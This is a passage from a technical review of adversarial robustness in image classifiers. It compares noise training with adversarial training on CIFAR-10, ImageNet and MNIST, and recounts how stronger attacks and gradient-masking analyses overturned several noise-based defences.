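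A photograph of a panda shows that the prediction can succeed for one wrong class and miss a closer error in another. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of the photograph "miniature poodle". The half-space formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error only 0.024 away, which the network labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the indri region were a half-space at that distance, about 38% of the noisy copies would land in it.

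Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each image and running 200 steps of PGD from each copy. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the largest value the inequality allows. Changing the shape of the error set could therefore add little distance around noisy images, and any large gain would have to come from fewer errors in noise. They conclude that adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing errors in noise.

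MNIST was an exception. The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists small ℓ∞ attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When the noise instead turned randomly chosen pixels black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. This is probably because the network learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as black or white. Small changes to a black pixel have no effect, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit. If the threshold were 0.5, noise with σ = 0.3 would push about 5% of black pixels over it and leave dozens of white specks on a digit. Thresholding works on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are already black or white, and it makes the network's response far from linear.

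### Learning to classify noisy images

If errors in noise imply nearby errors, one remedy would be to train on noise until the errors are gone. Ford and colleagues found that this works on the training images but not on new ones. They trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at the same noise level:

| σ | Training accuracy in noise | Test accuracy in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
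| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.15, the network classified noisy versions of its training images almost perfectly but misclassified more than a fifth of noisy test images, whereas an ordinary network misclassifies about 5% of clean ones. Some of the errors on noisy test images may be unavoidable, since heavy noise destroys detail in a 32 × 32 picture. The high training accuracy does not show that they are avoidable, because a network can memorise the labels of its training images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.4, accuracy in noise was 78.3% on training images and 65.2% on test images.

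With a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate in noise of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, each of those images is within 0.31 of an error.

### Noise accuracy as a check on defences

In the published version of their paper, Ford and colleagues use the link between noise and attacks to propose error in noise as a practical measure for evaluating defences. Finding the exact distance to the nearest error is intractable for large networks, and PGD can fail because of gradient masking. Measuring accuracy in noise requires only random draws and forward passes, so gradient masking cannot distort the result.

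They tried it on several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking. These defences compressed images as JPEGs, reduced the number of colour levels, removed noise, or randomly resized and padded the input. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise did. The same test would have given the inventors of these defences reason to doubt their claims.

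The check can be wrong in both directions. The MNIST network would fail it despite resisting small attacks, and a network whose errors lie in thin regions would pass. A test with 1,000 noisy copies per image also cannot reliably detect error rates much below 0.1%, and at σ = 0.1 even a flat boundary with that error rate is only 0.31 from the image. Failing the check is therefore a reason to suspect a defence, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested with attacks.

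### Later tests of the argument

Most networks choose between more than two classes, so several boundaries surround each image. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derived a formula for noise accuracy in this case. It uses a multivariate Gaussian distribution that accounts for the angles between boundaries. Adding up the error rates for the separate boundaries would count some noise more than once, because a single perturbation can cross several boundaries. With two classes, their formula reduces to the half-space formula.

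For a linear classifier with many classes, the half-space formula gives the shortest distance consistent with the error rate. At σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that distance is 0.23. If nine mutually perpendicular boundaries contribute equally to the error rate, each is about 0.31 away.

Han and colleagues applied the formula to neural networks by approximating each boundary as flat, and found their estimates accurate for standard networks. This supports a close link in practice between noise accuracy and boundary distance. Their simplest estimate uses the gradient at the clean image and becomes less accurate as σ or the boundary's curvature increases. For larger noise, they instead used a linear approximation fitted over a wider region, which is less informative about the error nearest the clean image.

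Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reached a conclusion that at first seems opposed to that of Ford and colleagues: random noise is a very poor way to find adversarial examples. They proved that if a flat boundary lies at distance d and the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r, with r at least d, then

error rate ≤ ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

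When r is five times d and n is 3,072, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, so no realistic amount of sampling would find an error.

The two results describe the same geometry with different amounts of noise. In the example from Ford and colleagues, the noise is 24 times as long as the attack, and the bound is 3.3%, which is compatible with their 1% error rate. The error rate shrinks exponentially as n grows if r stays at a fixed multiple of d, but if σ is fixed, the length of the noise grows with √n and the error rate stays the same. A network can therefore appear perfectly stable under noise five times as long as an attack and make errors only when the noise is much longer.

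Sutton and colleagues also showed that random noise rarely reveals the weakness when there is a gap, or margin, between the data and the boundary. In a model where two classes touch without a margin, the probability that random noise causes an error does not fall to zero as the dimension grows.

Their experiments used networks that each distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. In the median problem, an attack along a single gradient direction fooled the network on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. At least one perturbation caused an error on 0.17% of the images at twice the length of the attack, 2.6% at five times the length, and 41% at ten times.

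Two of their images allow a rough comparison with the half-space formula. An attack of length 1.94 fooled the network on a picture of a cat, and so did 4.15% of random perturbations ten times as long. For that error rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.61 to the nearest error. For a picture of an aeroplane, the attack had length 0.39 and the random error rate was 0.2%, which gives a distance of 0.20. In both cases the formula predicts a closer error than the attack found, which is plausible because the attack searched in only one direction. The noise results for these images therefore fit Ford and colleagues' view that errors in noise indicate nearby adversarial examples.

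Sutton and colleagues disagree more clearly with them about training. They trained networks on uniform rather than Gaussian noise and concluded that this lowered accuracy and did little to reduce vulnerability. With noise of up to 0.5 on each coordinate, test accuracy at telling birds from cats fell from 85.2% to 81.5%, and the share of vulnerable images rose from 90% to 98%. But the average length of a successful attack also rose, from 0.37 to 0.71. Their measure counts an image as vulnerable if any attack up to length 5 succeeds, which is ten times the RobustBench radius, so it can miss a large gain at shorter distances. Sutton and colleagues warn that some of the increase in length may come from the drop in accuracy, because images near the boundary are the most likely to leave the comparison. For aeroplanes and cars, the average length fell from 1.25 to 1.01.

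Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a much larger benefit from noise training on an artificial visual task, where they could approximate training on unlimited data. Ordinary test errors lay close to the true dividing line between the classes, but adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere. Restricting attacks to images the task could produce reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%. Training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the remaining errors lay near the true dividing line. The amount of data may explain part of the difference from CIFAR-10, where networks learn to handle noise far better on their training images than on new ones.

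Ford and colleagues apply the isoperimetric inequality only to Gaussian noise around a single image, so they do not need to assume that natural images are concentrated, meaning that any set holding even 1% of them lies close to almost all the rest. If natural images were concentrated in this way, errors on clean images would be enough to make adversarial examples inevitable. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on image datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* and found that concentration allowed far more robustness than the best networks had achieved. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the estimate in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they found that concentration would still permit an imperfect classifier to be more than 93% accurate under attack, up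 from an earlier estimate of about 82%. They did not build such a classifier, but their result means that clean errors and the spread of natural images cannot explain most of the vulnerability of current networks.

Adversarial examples can also exist without any ordinary errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a limit that depends on the distance between classes rather than on test error. If the attack radius is large enough for an attacker to make images from two classes identical, every classifier must misclassify one of them, even if it makes no mistakes on clean images. The limit does not apply at smaller radii.

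## Controlled comparisons on clean, noisy and attacked images

If a network's errors on noisy images are linked to its errors close to clean images, training with noise should give some protection against attacks, and adversarial training some protection against noise. A fair test needs networks that differ only in their training method. Zhang and colleagues built PRBench, a public benchmark of 229 networks, to make such comparisons. It covers seven image datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods.

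All the networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, usually for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The training noise is uniform, Gaussian or Laplace. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, both the noise and the PGD attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

Each network is then tested on images with random noise at four scales, from 8/255 (about 0.03) to 0.12, and against four attacks, of which AutoAttack is the strongest.

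### Results on CIFAR-10

The most detailed results are for ResNet-18, a common image network with about 12 million parameters. The table gives its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its probabilistic robustness to Gaussian noise at each scale.

| Measure | Standard training | Gaussian noise training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.85% | 93.32% | 83.83% |
| Robustness at scale 0.03 | 96.2% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
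| Robustness at scale 0.08 | 61.9% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| Robustness at scale 0.10 | 44.2% | 83.4% | 94.5% |
| Robustness at scale 0.12 | 30.6% | 70.5% | 91.5% |

Noise training lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and PGD training lowered it by 11. But PGD training gave the highest probabilistic robustness at every scale, even though the network had never trained on random noise.

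Only adversarial training helped against AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network classified 46.3% of attacked images correctly, while the standard network and a network trained on uniform noise both scored 0%. Zhang and colleagues report attacked accuracy for Gaussian noise training on two other datasets, CINIC-10 and ImageNet-50. It scored 0% on both, compared with 35.1% and 31.8% for PGD training.

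Weaker attacks can make noise training look slightly better. A larger network trained on uniform noise was 4.2% accurate after 10 steps of PGD and 0.7% after 20, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the type of adversarial training. Among the six types in the benchmark, clean accuracy on ResNet-18 ranged from 74.0% to 87.6%. The highest was for KL-PGD, which Zhang and colleagues designed as a diagnostic. Its attack moves the network's prediction as far as possible from the prediction on the clean image, without using the correct label. KL-PGD kept 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it recovered nearly four points of clean accuracy and lost less than two under attack.

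An epoch took 3 seconds with standard or uniform-noise training and 30 seconds with PGD training, or 5 minutes and 50 minutes over 100 epochs. For ViT-Large, a transformer with 307 million parameters, the times were 82 and 950 seconds per epoch. On ImageNet-50 they were 97 and 184 seconds, a much smaller ratio, probably because loading the larger images took much of the time.

### How strong the noise was

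The benchmark's noise scale, γ, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Zhang and colleagues don't state the σ of their Gaussian noise, but the results suggest a likely value. If they drew the noise with σ = γ and clipped values beyond ±γ to that limit, its standard deviation would be about 0.72γ, compared with γ/√3, or about 0.58γ, for uniform noise between −γ and γ.

On this reading, Gaussian noise at scale 0.08 is as strong as uniform noise at scale 0.10, since both have a standard deviation of about 0.057. The CIFAR-10 results match closely:

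| Training method | Robustness to Gaussian noise, scale 0.08 | Robustness to uniform noise, scale 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| Uniform noise | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| PGD | 96.7% | 96.6% |

The hardest Gaussian test, at scale 0.12, would then have a standard deviation of about 0.086, and the training noise, at scale 8/255, one of about 0.023. The noise-trained network was therefore tested on noise nearly four times as strong as its training noise. Zhang and colleagues report no attempt to tune the training noise to the test.

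Stronger training noise would probably have helped a good deal. At the same scale, Gaussian training noise was about 24% stronger than uniform training noise. Under uniform test noise at scale 0.12, the network trained on uniform noise had a probabilistic robustness of 70.5%. The network trained on Gaussian noise reached 85.3%, even though its training noise had a different distribution from the test noise. Its clean accuracy was less than one point lower.

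### Does robustness to noise come free?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, so there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. They call this a deliberately bold hypothesis, limit it to the settings they tested, and say it doesn't make other methods obsolete.

Probabilistic robustness, as measured in these comparisons, favours adversarial training because it excludes images that the network misclassifies when clean. These make up 16% of test images for the PGD-trained ResNet-18 and 7% for the noise-trained one. A user with noisy images would care about accuracy on all of them. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy slightly underestimates this accuracy.

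| Scale of Gaussian noise | Standard training (approx.) | Gaussian noise training (approx.) | PGD training (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91.2% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| 0.08 | 58.7% | 86.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.10 | 41.9% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 0.12 | 29.0% | 65.8% | 76.7% |

By this measure, noise training is ahead until the noise scale reaches nearly 0.10, about three times the scale used in its training. PGD training does worse than standard training at the mildest scale, but it has an advantage at the highest scales, even though the noise there is far stronger than its attack radius. This could matter to someone who can't predict how noisy the images will be.

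When the noise level is known in advance, training at that level looks better than adversarial training. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.075 and measured a noise accuracy of 90.4%. At the benchmark's scale of 0.10, where the standard deviation is about 0.072, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 reaches about 79.2% and a larger PGD-trained network, WideResNet-28-10, about 82.4%. The two studies used different training recipes, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points or more.

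The comparison also changes with the dataset. The next table applies the same approximation to uniform noise at scale 0.12. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with downscaled ImageNet images, and ImageNet-50 has 50 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels. ViT-Base is a transformer pretrained on other images.

| Dataset and network | Standard training (approx.) | Gaussian noise training (approx.) | PGD training (approx.) |
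|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.6% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Base | 80.3% | 89.3% | 84.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| CINIC-10, ResNet-18 | 1.1% | 44.0% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-18 | 69.9% | 72.0% | 58.8% |

PGD training is clearly ahead only on CINIC-10, where the standard network fails almost completely. On SVHN and ImageNet-50, it does worse than even standard training. The ranking on ImageNet-50 depends heavily on the measure, however. PGD training has the highest probabilistic robustness, at 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for noise training and 87.5% for standard training, but its clean accuracy is only 63.3%, about 16 points below the other two.

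MNIST is an exception even by the benchmark's own measure. The training limit was 0.3, and the hardest test used a scale of 0.45. Under Gaussian noise at that scale, the PGD-trained network had a probabilistic robustness of 90.4%, compared with 99.5% for a network trained on Laplace noise. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' MNIST results.

Adversarial training therefore often improves robustness to noise, but it requires extra computation and lowers clean accuracy, sometimes by enough to cancel the gain.

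### Why noise-trained networks still fail under attack

A noise-trained network can be right on more than 90% of noisy images and wrong on every attacked one. The half-space formula shows why these results are compatible. Take an image that a network misclassifies in 1% of noisy copies at scale 0.12. If the boundary is flat, it is about 0.20 away in Euclidean distance. (The clipped noise isn't exactly Gaussian, but its total effect in the direction of the boundary is a sum of thousands of small independent terms, which is very nearly Gaussian.)

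An ℓ∞ attack can cover that distance with tiny changes to each pixel. If the direction towards the boundary is spread over all 3,072 coordinates, with sizes like those of random Gaussian draws, an attack of radius ε moves the image about 44ε towards the boundary. It then needs an ε of only 0.0045, just over one step on the 255-step pixel scale. If the network misclassified only one noisy copy in a million, the attack would need about 2.4 steps, still fewer than the eight AutoAttack is allowed.

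Robustness to attacks protects against noise much more than robustness to noise protects against attacks. If an image withstands every attack of radius 8/255, the same flat boundary must be at least 1.39 away. That is 16 times the standard deviation of the noise at scale 0.12, so noise would almost never cause an error.

The result is weaker if the network relies on fewer pixels. If the direction towards the boundary depends equally on only 100 coordinates, the boundary could be as close as 0.31, and noise would still cause an error in only about one copy in 7,000.

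Real decision boundaries curve, so these figures are only illustrations, but they fit the general pattern. AutoAttack changes about 45% of the PGD-trained ResNet-18's correct predictions, while an average perturbation at scale 0.12 changes 8.5%. Many images misclassified under attack are still classified correctly under most random noise.

Noise training does help against much smaller attacks. In an earlier test on ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues took an existing ResNet-50, trained it further with noise, and attacked it with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale.

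| Training method (ImageNet, ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, radius 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Noise training raised accuracy on attacked images by ten points without reducing clean accuracy. But the attack still changed most of the noise-trained network's correct predictions, compared with only about 3% of the adversarially trained network's. The attack's pixel changes were small enough to disappear when the image was rounded to 8-bit values. The newer benchmark allows changes of up to 8/255, 31 times as large, which explains how noise training can help against the smaller attack and score 0% on the benchmark.

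### The gap between training and test images

Both methods work better on the images a network trained on than on new ones. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 was 49.5% accurate on test images under 20 steps of PGD. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 25.0 percentage points between training and test images, so its accuracy on attacked training images was about 74.5%.

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. Its gap was smaller, at 16.1 points, and its test accuracy under the same attack was higher, at 53.2%.

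With uniform-noise training, the gap between training images and unseen images under attack was only 0.04 points, because the network failed on nearly all of both. The benchmark's combined score, which adds up seven measures, rewards a small gap even when, as here, it is no advantage. Adversarial methods still rank highest when the seven measures have equal weight.

Random noise gives a more useful comparison. Under Gaussian noise at scale 0.03, the reported gaps between training and test images were 6.4 points for standard training, 5.7 for Gaussian noise training and 11.2 for PGD training. These figures make sense as gaps in accuracy over all images, which would make the PGD-trained network about 94.6% accurate on noisy training images and 83.4% accurate on noisy test images. They can't be gaps in probabilistic robustness as the benchmark defines it, because PGD training scored 99.5% on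 test images by that measure, so its score on training images would have to be above 110%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the larger gap for adversarial training with a theoretical bound. They consider how much the trained network would change if one of its N training images were different. After T training steps, under their assumptions,

gap ≤ 1/N + (2L² + NLη)T / (b(N − 1)).

L limits how fast the loss can change as the parameters θ change, and b limits how fast its gradient can change. η allows for sudden jumps in the gradient. A small change in θ can make a very different perturbation the worst one, so adversarial training has an η above zero. Random noise doesn't depend on θ, so noise training has η = 0.

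When η = 0, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the training set grows, but when η is above zero, it levels off at LηT/b. This plausibly explains the difference, but the bound is loose. In the bound's basic form, η stays above zero even when the attack radius is zero and adversarial training becomes standard training. A larger upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual gap is larger.

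The gap for noise training may also be small because the noise was mild. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, the gap between training and test accuracy on noisy images was 5.2 points at σ = 0.025, close to the benchmark's 5.7. At σ = 0.15 it was 22.4 points, nearly as large as the gap for PGD training under attack.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found a closer similarity between the two methods. They split a network's error on clean test images into variance and bias. The variance measures how much the predictions change when the network trains on a different sample of images. The bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many such networks. They estimated both by dividing the training set into separate parts and comparing networks trained on each.

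As the attack radius increased, the bias rose steadily and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the network could no longer fit all the attacked training images. Yu and colleagues defined this as a training error above 2% under attack. They saw this pattern on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Training with fresh Gaussian noise on every batch produced the same pattern as the noise level increased. When Yu and colleagues added noise to the training images only once, before training, both the bias and the variance kept rising, probably because a network can memorise a fixed set of noisy images, however heavy the noise, but cannot memorise noise that changes with every batch. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on perturbations that change during training and doesn't require an attack that adapts to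 the network. Their experiments do not match the noise level σ to the attack size ε, so they cannot show which method increases clean error more at a comparable strength.

Yu and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training early lowered the variance but slightly raised the bias, while widening the network lowered only the variance. Most of the error was bias, so neither change could reduce the error much. Adding unlabelled images, or starting from a network pretrained on other data, did lower the bias.

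Pretraining of this kind improves clean accuracy more reliably than accuracy under attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a ViT-Large pretrained on other images reached 87.9% clean accuracy after PGD training on CIFAR-10, four points above a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. It also classified about 97% of training images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. But its test accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.1%, three points below that of the much smaller ResNet-18.

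## Tests of noise-based defences offered as substitutes

Plain noise training gave no protection against AutoAttack in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Several groups have proposed noise as a replacement for adversarial training that needs less computation, usually combined with another change to the network or its loss. In their own tests, accuracy under attack often approached or exceeded that of adversarial training. Stronger attacks have since overturned several of these results.

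### Noise with a capped activation

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, combined noise training with a capped ReLU. An ordinary ReLU's output has no upper limit, so a small disturbance can grow from layer to layer. In their experiments, they capped the output at 1. They trained on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, and tested without noise. They argued that adversarial training protects an image only in the few directions an attack has tried, while noise covers many directions with almost no extra computation.

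In one of their tests, the attack had full access to the network (a white-box attack) and increased the size of an FGSM perturbation until the prediction changed. The network trained on noise, with an ordinary ReLU, kept 74.0% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for adversarial training. However, the attack was too weak to rank defences, because it failed on about half the images even when the network had no defence (52.1% accuracy). The adversarial training also used only one-step FGSM examples rather than PGD.

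Zantedeschi and colleagues also ran black-box tests, building the attacks on a different, undefended network. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy on transferred FGSM examples from 51.6% to 60.0%. On examples from three other attacks, accuracy was slightly lower than with no defence.

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and ran their existing attack on it without modification. The attack searches for the shortest ℓ2 change that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class. It succeeded on every image. That alone is not surprising, because the attack had no limit on the size of the change, so the distances are more informative:

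| Training | Mean distance, MNIST | Mean distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Capped ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise and capped ReLU | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise training increased the distance to adversarial examples by about 30% on MNIST and a little under 20% on CIFAR-10, and the capped ReLU added almost nothing. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training increases the distance far more. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, so the nearest misclassified input of any class would usually be closer than the examples it found.

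### Penalties on the logits

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found another candidate through a control experiment. Their main method penalised differences between a network's logits for an image and for an attacked version of it. The control, clean logit pairing, instead paired random clean images, usually from different classes, and the resulting networks were surprisingly robust. Kannan et al. suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly. Both methods worked best with Gaussian noise added during training, and neither requires attacked images.

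Kannan and colleagues added noise during training and switched it off at test time. On MNIST, against a 40-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, noise alone gave about 25% accuracy, logit squeezing with noise 86.4%, and adversarial training 93.2%. On SVHN, against a ten-step attack with a radius of 12/255, clean logit pairing reached 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4%. The researchers hoped these results would lead to effective defences that are "essentially free".

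Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested both methods again. The original networks were not public, so they trained their own, with σ = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10. They searched for the step size and number of steps that made PGD most effective, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. An image counted as correct only if every run failed. These are the results on MNIST at a radius of 0.3:

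| Training | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Noise and logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack reversed the ranking. Under ten steps of PGD at a radius of 16/255, logit squeezing with noise was 27.0% accurate and adversarial training 16.0%. With 400 steps and 100 starts, their accuracies fell to 1.7% and 6.7%. Adversarial training also did poorly, but the radius was twice the usual one and the network was small. Mosbach and colleagues found that accuracy with both penalties collapsed in the same way on Tiny ImageNet, but they did not test SVHN.

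### How a network can hide its errors from an attack

If the loss around an image has many separate peaks, a single run of PGD usually climbs to a nearby one, which may be too low to change the prediction. If one starting point in a thousand leads to an error, a single run misses it 99.9% of the time, but 10,000 runs almost always find it. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many such peaks in networks trained with the logit penalties. The penalties had caused gradient masking, making errors harder to find without removing them.

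*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways a defence can obscure the gradients that attacks rely on. Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others process the input through so many stages that the gradient vanishes or explodes, or make random choices at test time, so that the gradient changes with every draw. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

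They also listed warning signs of gradient masking:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps;
- attacks built on another network succeed more often than attacks with full access;
- an attack with no size limit still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses;
- a much larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. Ford and colleagues proposed a noise test to expose doubtful defences, but it does not help with the methods in this section, because training on noise raises accuracy in noise whether or not it moves the nearest error farther away.

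Label smoothing, a common way to discourage overconfident predictions, can mask gradients even without noise. With ten classes and a smoothing factor α, it lowers the training target for the correct class from 100% to 1 − α + α/10 and raises the target for each of the others from zero to α/10. At α = 0.9, the targets are 19% and 9%. A network matches them when the correct logit is ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75, above each of the others.

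Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at a radius of 8/255. Its accuracy was 67.2% under one-step FGSM and 74.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so the simpler attack did more damage. An attack with 20 restarts from more varied starting points cut its accuracy to 0.15%. The same attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 51.2% to 49.1%.

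Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, name label smoothing as a major cause of a subtler problem, in which one logit's gradient dominates the attack. An attack succeeds when a wrong class's logit rises above the correct one. It can raise the wrong logit or lower the correct one, but the two may require opposite changes to the image. If the correct logit has a much larger gradient, PGD keeps lowering it, even if the wrong logit also falls and the prediction stays the same. Ma and colleagues therefore attack one logit at a time before combining the two. For six of 17 defences based on adversarial training, this lowered measured accuracy by over two points more than the best earlier single attack did. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also reports that label smoothing can inflate the measured robustness of adversarial training, so the problem is not limited to noise-based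 methods.

### Label smoothing and logit squeezing with noise

In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) made the most ambitious claim for noise. They combined noise training with strong versions of these two techniques and reported higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training achieved.

Their explanation starts from a linear approximation. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and z_j the logit of a wrong one. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can reduce the difference between them by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of that difference. The prediction therefore changes at a radius of about

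ε = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁.

The radius is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. For example, a logit gap of 6 and a gradient gap of 300 give a radius of 0.02, or about five steps on the 255-step pixel scale. Dividing every logit by ten divides both gaps by ten and leaves the radius at 0.02. Shrinking the logits therefore protects the model only if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor than the logit gap.

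Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training has this effect and tried to reproduce it without attacks. Label smoothing alone did not work, because the logit gap shrank as well. On MNIST, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 0% with label smoothing alone, about 11% with noise alone (σ = 0.5), and 76.8% with both. They suggest that label smoothing and logit squeezing flatten the logits only around the training images, and that noise extends the flat region to the surrounding points, where an attack searches.

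The formula uses gradients at the clean image, so it overestimates the robustness of a network that is flat there but steep a little further out. The evidence for the formula on CIFAR-10 comes from a one-step attack, which makes the same linear approximation. For an adversarially trained network, the formula predicted 55.0% accuracy, close to the 56.2% that Shafahi and colleagues measured under FGSM. Under 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 45.8%.

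Their main results on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255 and with the noise off at test time, were as follows:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, noise of σ ≈ 0.08 | 92.9% | 75.3% | 43.0% |
| Logit squeezing, noise of σ ≈ 0.08 | 92.7% | 76.4% | 52.6% |
| Logit squeezing, noise of σ ≈ 0.12 | 90.5% | 72.1% | 52.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 45.8% |

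Shafahi and colleagues then attacked the logit-squeezed network with σ ≈ 0.12 more heavily. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. They acknowledge that the network is less robust than an adversarially trained one, but count its higher clean accuracy, speed and resistance to transferred attacks as advantages. They also argue that gradient masking is not the cause, because an attack with no size limit reduced accuracy to 0% and the loss looked smooth around eight test images. But they plotted the loss along random directions, which could easily miss a small set of directions that lead to an error. The 11-point drop with 1,000 steps also suggests that 20 steps were too few.

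The CIFAR-100 results follow a similar pattern. The better logit-squeezed network was 37.1%, 30.9%, 26.5% and 26.0% accurate under 7, 20, 100 and 200 steps of PGD. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 20.1% to 16.5% and then stayed there. Logit squeezing remained well ahead, but the adversarially trained network was trained on only two-step attacks, a much weaker form of adversarial training than the seven-step version used on CIFAR-10.

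A re-test by Mosbach and colleagues casts serious doubt on logit squeezing with Gaussian noise as a defence on MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD for a network trained with a squeezing penalty weight of 0.5 and noise of σ = 0.5. Mosbach and colleagues trained a network with the same settings and measured 70.6% under a similar attack. When they ran the attack with 10,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 5.0%. The network trained by Shafahi and colleagues probably had the same weakness.

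The CIFAR-10 results are harder to judge because Shafahi and colleagues used larger networks, heavier noise and a much larger penalty weight than Mosbach and colleagues. The collapse of one group's networks therefore does not prove that the other's would collapse. Still, the figure of 40.9% is only an upper limit on the tested network's accuracy under attack, and it comes from PGD alone, which is a less reliable test than AutoAttack.

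### Attacking a network that is random at test time

All the defences so far add noise only during training. The trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so an attack can compute its exact gradient. Other defences also add noise at test time, and the attacker cannot know which noise the next prediction will use.

Running ordinary PGD on such a network can make it look much more robust than it is. Each step follows the gradient for one random draw, which may point in a poor direction for most other draws. The attacker needs a change that raises the loss on average. Athalye and colleagues compute its direction using the identity

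∇E[ L(θ, x + δ + ν, y) ] = E[ ∇L(θ, x + δ + ν, y) ],

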